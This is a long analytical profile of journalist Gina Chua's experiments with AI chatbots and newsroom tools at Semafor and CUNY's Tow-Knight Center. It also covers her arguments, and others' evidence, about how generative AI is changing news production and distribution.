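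She ran those copy-editing tests on a Friday. When she repeated them on the Tuesday, Claude behaved differently. She supposed that someone had changed its limits or that it had learned something new. A single retest cannot show whether Claude had changed, because chatbots may also vary their answers to the same request. She concluded that newsrooms did not control these tools, and compared them to a washing machine that might decide next week that you should wear your clothes a little longer to save water.

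In December 2023 she spent a weekend building three chatbots, each of which was supposed to answer from a small set of documents. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, has the software look up relevant passages and base its answer on them, which makes it less likely to invent things. She described the results in *How less, not more, data, could help journalism*:

- A research bot answered questions from half a dozen stories by Semafor's Liz Hoffman about the investment firm 777 Partners. It linked to the passages it used, so that a reporter could check them.
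- A conversational bot used the same stories but talked as if to an acquaintance over a meal. (When Chua asked for a friend over a drink, the language became too salty.) Asked whether she should worry about her investments, it gave advice that was in none of the stories.
- A style bot gave guidance from the Trans Journalists Association, on whose board she sits. It got the gist of the guide but not its exact wording. Asked whether she should marry her partner, it said it could not answer and then offered some advice anyway.

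Chua thought the investment answer "isn't bad", because readers might well want to know. But the bot had gone beyond its documents, and it had been given so few mainly to prevent that. She later built another bot around the US Justice Department's definition of a hate crime. It assessed whether an imagined attack would qualify and gave reasons. Quartz reported that this bot and the style bot both worked well, but gave no test results.

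Staff began regularly using an internal editing bot that helped them proofread, and MISO, a tool that searched for coverage of a story in other outlets and languages. MISO grew out of breaking-news reporter JD Capelouto's experiments with OpenAI's tool for making custom versions of ChatGPT, and Chua and her colleagues refined it. The name stands for Multilingual Insight Search Optimiser and is also a joke about Semafor's publishing software, Soup.

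A reporter typed in a subject, and a few minutes later MISO returned summaries of relevant articles, with links. The reporter then chose the ones that offered a distinct angle for Signals, a format that Semafor launched on 5 February 2024. A Signals story opens with a few paragraphs of basic facts, followed by a selection of credited views from other sources. Reporters did not have to use MISO, and those who did were expected to read the articles themselves. "Obviously you don't just trust the summary," Chua said in *Semafor executive editor Gina Chua explains its Microsoft-sponsored 'Signals' format* (Maher, 2024).

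Chua said Semafor had not yet seen many cases of MISO making things up. Its more obvious limits were that it worked only in English, Spanish and Mandarin, and that it had nothing to find when a story had just broken or was Semafor's own exclusive. She valued it most as "a breadth tool" that would lead reporters to sources they would not have thought to look for. Two days after the launch, Maher counted the sources in 12 Signals stories. Only 15 of the 62 were based outside the United States, Britain and Australia, and The New York Times appeared most often. Chua replied that with unfamiliar voices "you want to err on the side of caution". This early count covered the sources reporters chose to cite, which may have been a narrower range than MISO found.

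### Money from AI companies

Microsoft sponsored Signals and helped Semafor refine the tool. Neither company disclosed the price, but a person familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that it was "substantial" for Semafor's business. Chua stressed that the newsroom had built MISO itself. When Press Gazette asked which company had approached the other, she said only that they had been talking about how Semafor could use such tools better.

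Some journalists fear that newsrooms will come to depend on AI companies as they once depended on Facebook. Nikita Roy, who runs an AI training programme at CUNY's journalism school, told Quartz that the situation is different now because newsrooms are customers, which gives them power. Her argument does not fit the Signals deal very well, because in that deal the technology company was paying the newsroom.

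Semafor's most public dispute over a sponsor was about the oil company Chevron, whose logo appeared at the top of Semafor's first climate newsletter. After climate journalists protested, the Smiths moved the logo from the top. Justin Smith defended advertising that followed the industry's usual guidelines as "the right way to go". The climate editor left within months, complaining that Semafor depended too much on Chevron. Semafor said advertising did not influence its coverage.

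The same objection could apply to Semafor's coverage of AI. Its advisory board includes Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. In October 2026, after Chua had stepped down as executive editor, Semafor launched a weekly show on which its technology editor interviews AI executives and others. The show's exclusive sponsor is Google Workspace with Gemini, office software that includes Google's AI, according to Katz (2026) in *Semafor Names Reed Albergotti San Francisco Bureau Chief With New AI Podcast*.

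### Executive editor at large

Chua became executive editor at large in 2025, the year she took charge of the Tow-Knight Center. The exact date is hard to establish, partly because Semafor's website shows her current title even on her article from launch day. By October 2025, Semafor's online staff list named Gina Chon, a former Reuters columnist with a similar name, as executive editor.

Her most substantial Semafor article of that year, *The ease of vibe coding could upend the economics of scarcity*, appeared in June. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and having AI write the code. At Reuters, Chua recalled, a team of developers built tools for a newsroom of 2,500. Because the developers' time was scarce, she had to gather requirements and make a business case for each feature. At Semafor, which had a newsroom of 40, she and one other journalist, neither of them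 a technologist, were building tools in their spare time. They had spent less than half a day planning how the tools would fit together.

Their tools checked stories against the house style, suggested headlines, found related coverage in several languages and predicted angry tweets. Another tool listed what an article presented as fact, what was the writer's analysis or assumption, and how the article framed the issue. Reporters using the Semaform are meant to make much the same distinctions themselves.

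Chua argued that when code costs almost nothing, a tool no longer needs many users to be worth making. She had built two the day before, one on a whim, and did not know how many colleagues would want them. She suggested it might be cheaper to make a tool and throw it away than to research whether anyone needed it. She acknowledged the risk of security flaws, bad design and incompatible systems, and said someone would still have to oversee the results. She did not say who checked the tools' output or how often they failed. Her comparison with Reuters also covers mainly the cost of building software, but a newsroom that relies on a tool has to maintain it after its author moves on.

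Semafor made its first annual profit in 2025, when more than half of its revenue came from events. Justin Smith had been in the events business since the early 1990s, when he organised a summit in Beijing for the International Herald Tribune. In January 2026, Semafor raised $30 million at a valuation of $330 million.

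## The Tow-Knight Center, teaching and boards

Alongside her newsroom jobs, Chua has taught graduate classes at Columbia University, New York University, Hong Kong University and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Her subjects were the business models of journalism, Excel as a reporting tool, and numeracy in the newsroom, according to (Re)Structured News. She also started a fellowship, and raised the money for it, that let promising Asian journalists study business and economic reporting at New York University.

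Chua writes that she has sat on the boards of non-profit news organisations and of funders, without naming them. The Online News Association (ONA) names one, the Institute for Nonprofit News, which supports a network of non-profit newsrooms. ONA gave her its Impact Award, for innovation in digital journalism, in 2021. At the time she was also working on the Tiny News Collective, which offers tools and advice to people starting news outlets for their communities.

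She and Aron Pilhofer, a former New York Times editor, founded the Sigma Awards, an international data journalism competition that first gave prizes in 2020. She is on the board of the Trans Journalists Association and was one of the nine original judges of the Collier Award for journalism ethics.

### A center for "journalism futures"

CUNY's journalism school founded the Tow-Knight Center in 2010 with support from the Tow Foundation and the Knight Foundation. (Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism is separate.) In its first five years, according to its own history, the Tow-Knight Center taught journalists to start businesses and launched the first American master's degree in entrepreneurial journalism. It then worked on business models and on newsrooms' relations with their readers.

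Chua took over as executive director of the center in 2025. In a Bluesky post on 12 November, Chua (2025) announced that it would become the Tow-Knight Center for Journalism Futures and would focus on how generative AI changes the way people find and use news.

In *Report Card* (2026), Chua and Adiel Kaplan, the center's program director, list what the center did in its first year. It held small salons for journalists, technologists, investors and funders under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. It began a series of workshops on redesigning how information reaches people, ran others for the school's students, and sent two students on a new internship in building AI products. It also built experimental tools, including some that let readers compare how different outlets cover the same story. A year is probably too short to show whether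 any newsroom changed because of this work.

### The three AI editors

In late 2025, Chua described some of her own tools to the Nieman Fellows, journalists who spend a year studying at Harvard. Nieman Reports, the magazine of the foundation that runs the programme, published the conversation as *How can we have the best of machines*. She had built three editors in Claude, using a feature for making small interactive programs inside the chat.

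The first is a "grumpy" copy editor, which suggests how to make a story shorter and quicker to read. The structural editor works within the story's thesis, checks the organisation and narrative, and suggests what to tighten or remove. The conceptual editor is for checking whether the story is the right one to write. Chua told Nieman Reports that this was "outsourcing critical thinking", but that a writer could also treat the tool as a mentor or a smart intern.

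In *Process Over Persona*, a later post on (Re)Structured News, she was sceptical of giving a chatbot a role to play, which is roughly what the three editors do. She wrote that telling a model it is a literary agent may make it sound like one but does not give it an agent's knowledge. She compared this to asking George Clooney for medical advice because he had played a doctor on television.

Chua spent a couple of days with Claude breaking an editor's work into steps, and turned them into a tool that analyzes an article in a fixed order. It first identifies the article's stated thesis, then what its real thesis seems to be. For example, a story about a mayor who owns more $200,000 watches than he can afford may be ostensibly about his taste, but its real point is probably that he is corrupt.

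The tool then lists the facts that support the thesis and how well the writer has sourced each one. It also lists the assumptions and checks whether the analysis's chain of reasoning is complete. It then tests whether the thesis would still hold if each core assumption or piece of analysis were false. It can use the results to write separate notes for the reporter, an editor, a journalism teacher or the public.

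Chua tried the tool on a New York Times story about AI and misinformation after shootings in Minneapolis. The story described an AI-generated image and the harassment of two men named Steve Grove. The tool generated a note to the reporter with the objection that nothing connected the image to the harassment, since people might have searched for the name and found the wrong man. If the note was correct about the story, an editor would want to close that gap before publication.

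However, Chua tested the tool on only three stories, and it kept timing out. She also judged the output herself and admitted that she had done no serious quality testing.

Chua has softened her low opinion of machine writing since her "cybernetic newsroom" days at Reuters. She told CJR, for an article about a Cleveland newsroom's AI rewrite desk, that AI is better at editing than writing but could plausibly write simple stories.

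### What happens when writing is cheap

Chua set out the consequences in *What the Future Looks Like* (2025), an essay for the Columbia Journalism Review. She starts with what readers want. A small-business owner in Gahanna, Ohio, needs to know how a change in state tax policy will affect her, and a long New York Times analysis for a general audience is a slow way to find out. Chua expects AI systems to answer such questions directly, producing news on the spot for each reader.

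She then divides journalism into seven tasks: asking questions, finding facts, analysing them, adding context, writing the narrative, distributing it and engaging with readers. Journalists have put much of their effort and identity into narrative. But most news is a plain account of a fire, a council vote or a president's remarks, which language models can write competently and tailor to each reader at almost no extra cost. Chua argues that text loses value when anyone can produce it, and that the value moves to gathering good facts and, above all, to understanding who the readers are and what they need.

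She told the Nieman Fellows that a newsroom could not rely on selling facts to AI companies, because copyright protects the wording of a story but not the facts in it. She said a newsroom that only supplied AI companies would soon go out of business, so it needed its own relationship with readers. On jobs, she said, "We are not in the business of keeping journalists employed." She argued that if doctors rejected a tool that improved public health because it would put 80 per cent of them out of work, reporters would treat them as selfish.

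In the essay, she expects news organisations to become smaller and closer to their communities. Agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press will probably still help supply global information. Medium-sized city papers are most at risk, since they are too small to produce major investigations regularly and too large to know their readers well.

On AlaskaNews, AI agents turn public documents, filings and videos into stories and publish most of them without human review. Nat Herz, executive editor of the Anchorage Press, wrote that the site held far more than any "rational, healthy reader" would want to sort through. Chua (2026), in *Judgment Call*, replied that the alternative to such stories is "a *lack* of stories", and that AI agents will increasingly do the sorting.

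That deals with the volume, but Herz had also asked about the founders' political leanings, since one of them is a spokesman for Alaska's Republican governor. Chua called these good questions but did not pursue them. They matter more because people check so little of the site's output.

### Are readers moving to AI?

In her essay, Chua cited 2025 figures from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that about 7 per cent of adults and 15 per cent of under-25s used chatbots for news. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) put weekly use at 10 per cent overall and 17 per cent in the youngest age group. Only 1 per cent of people called AI their main source of news. Press Gazette reported that chatbot use for news was not rising in Britain or the United States.

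The worldwide trend is in the direction Chua predicted, but not yet in the United States, where she set her essay's examples. However, the survey counted only standalone chatbots, and many people now see AI summaries in ordinary search results. Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*. AI summaries may explain part of that fall.

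The survey also gives some support to her account of what people want. The most common use of chatbots for news was asking a follow-up question, which 42 per cent of users reported. However, 18 per cent of the keenest followers of news used chatbots, compared with 7 per cent of people who look at news once a day. Chua hopes that AI will help communities that news organisations have served badly, but these figures do not yet show it reaching people who get little news.

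### Wrong answers and separate realities

When Chua wrote her essay, the strongest evidence against relying on AI for news came from a study that the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025).

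The 45 per cent figure covers several kinds of fault. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading credits, affected 31 per cent of answers, and major errors of fact affected 20 per cent. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. The EBU noted some improvement on an earlier BBC test, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

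Chua told the Nieman Fellows that she had "some problems with their methodology", which she does not explain in the published excerpts, but that "the core findings are not wrong". She argued that people would use AI for news anyway, that more would do so as it improved, and that journalists gained nothing by complaining about it.

This is a reason for journalists to get involved, but it does not show that the answers will be good enough. Chua later conceded as much in (Re)Structured News' *WWCD?*, where she responded to criticisms of her ideas that she had requested from Claude and ChatGPT. She wrote that pointing to people's existing use of chatbots "isn't really a defense".

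One of those criticisms was that when a story has 100,000 versions, it is hard to find an error or say who is responsible for it. Chua proposed regular audits, automated tests that compare answers with a store of structured facts, and quick public corrections, with a human in charge. These checks would suit a newsroom's own system, but it would be much harder for a newsroom to audit another company's chatbot.

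In her essay, Chua warned that accurate answers could still divide people by creating "filter bubbles of one", in which readers share fewer facts and perspectives. She proposes adding "a little cognitive friction" by briefly showing readers which questions other people asked, how others see the subject and which facts their version left out. She has built prototypes but struggled to keep the additions short. Readers who came for a quick answer may also ignore them.

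Chua believes a newsroom that serves its readers unusually well can earn money from subscriptions, advertising, events or donations, but she calls this "an article of faith". Her essay's example of close service to a community is Homicide Watch, whose original site had closed years earlier.

The Reuters Institute doubts that individual publishers can match chatbots at personalised answers, and suggests that they invest in distinctive journalism. Chua thinks that a local education site could do better than the technology companies because it knows its readers. The site may have a better idea of what parents want to know about a particular school, but a chatbot that someone uses every day for work and shopping could easily have more information about that person.

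### "Three-Layer Cake"

In October 2026 the center published a 16-page report, "Three-Layer Cake", which drew together what Chua and Kaplan had learned from the year's salons, workshops and experiments. The title refers to kueh lapis, a layered Southeast Asian dessert. In *Commons Ground*, Chua and Kaplan (2026) summarise the layers as the consumption, synthesis and creation of information.

Creation includes the reporting needed to find out what a school board decided. Synthesis combines that fact with others into an answer or a story, and consumption is a parent asking for it and reading it. A printed newspaper handled the first two and had considerable control over the third. If AI systems take over synthesis, a newsroom can report accurately and still have little control over what the parent reads.

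Chua had described the danger in an earlier post, (Re)Structured News' *Layer Cake*. That post also used the cake metaphor, but its layers were verifying facts, recording who verified them, and delivering them in the reader's interest. A summary could mislead readers with accurate facts if it reported that a mayor owns more property than his salary could buy but left out that he inherited a billion dollars. She wants AI agents to have a duty to their users similar to the one some financial advisers have to their clients.

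*Identity Crisis* (Chua, 2026) describes three choices that a newsroom acting alone still has: offer a voice so distinctive that people want to read the whole piece, help a community find information from any source, or supply facts in bulk to others. She expects many journalists to want the first, which is hard to do really well. The second wins few prizes, and the third will face more competition and lower prices.

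Chua and Kaplan nevertheless think the most useful changes require newsrooms to act together. Each newsroom has good reason to guard its reporting and its own readers. "Given a newsroom to run and protect, that's what I would do too," they concede in their post. But if every newsroom does this, much of what AI systems tell everyone else will come from other suppliers, who may care less about the public.

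Chua and Kaplan propose common standards for metadata, the labels attached to a piece of information that can record, for example, who verified it. They also propose common ways to share reporting and pay for it. A sports site and an education site could then exchange stories about school sports, and each could send them to the readers most likely to want them. Joint payment systems are already in development, but they argue that payment alone would not solve the underlying problem.

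The plan's main weakness, which they identify themselves, is that none of it would help a newsroom's finances on the first day or even after a year, and small newsrooms have the least time to spare. Structured journalism had a similar problem, but under the new plan some of the benefit would also go to other newsrooms.

Chua and Kaplan hope that funders and journalism support organisations will coordinate the effort. AI companies would also have to cooperate, since the labels are useless if their systems ignore them, and the sourcing failures in the broadcasters' study are discouraging.

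*Journalism Zero* (2025), from Columbia's Tow Center, draws a different lesson from the industry's history with technology companies. It argues that the most promising innovations in news came from newsrooms that protected themselves from the platforms' business models. Its examples include newsletters and podcasts, which reach audiences directly. One news executive said that publishers had built their audiences in rented space, "and then the landlord evicted us". Google and Facebook had each promised $1 billion for news over three years, but Google later cut back its work with publishers and Facebook withdrew.

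Chua thinks newsrooms missed the internet and social media because they insisted on seeing these technologies as they wished them to be. The two accounts agree on the value of a direct relationship with readers but differ on how much effort newsrooms should put into supplying the intermediaries. Traffic data cited by the Tow Center supports caution. TollBit, a marketplace for publishers and AI firms, found that AI search bots sent 95.7 per cent less click-through traffic than ordinary Google search, so newsrooms that supply AI systems would need to earn money from something other than visits.

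The Tow Center based its report on 34 interviews from 2024 and does not claim that they represent the industry. Many interviewees also thought publishers could not avoid the platforms, and they repeatedly called for more collaboration within journalism, which is close to what Chua and Kaplan want. Protecting a newsroom's direct relationship with its readers does little for the people Chua most hopes AI will help, who were never its readers.
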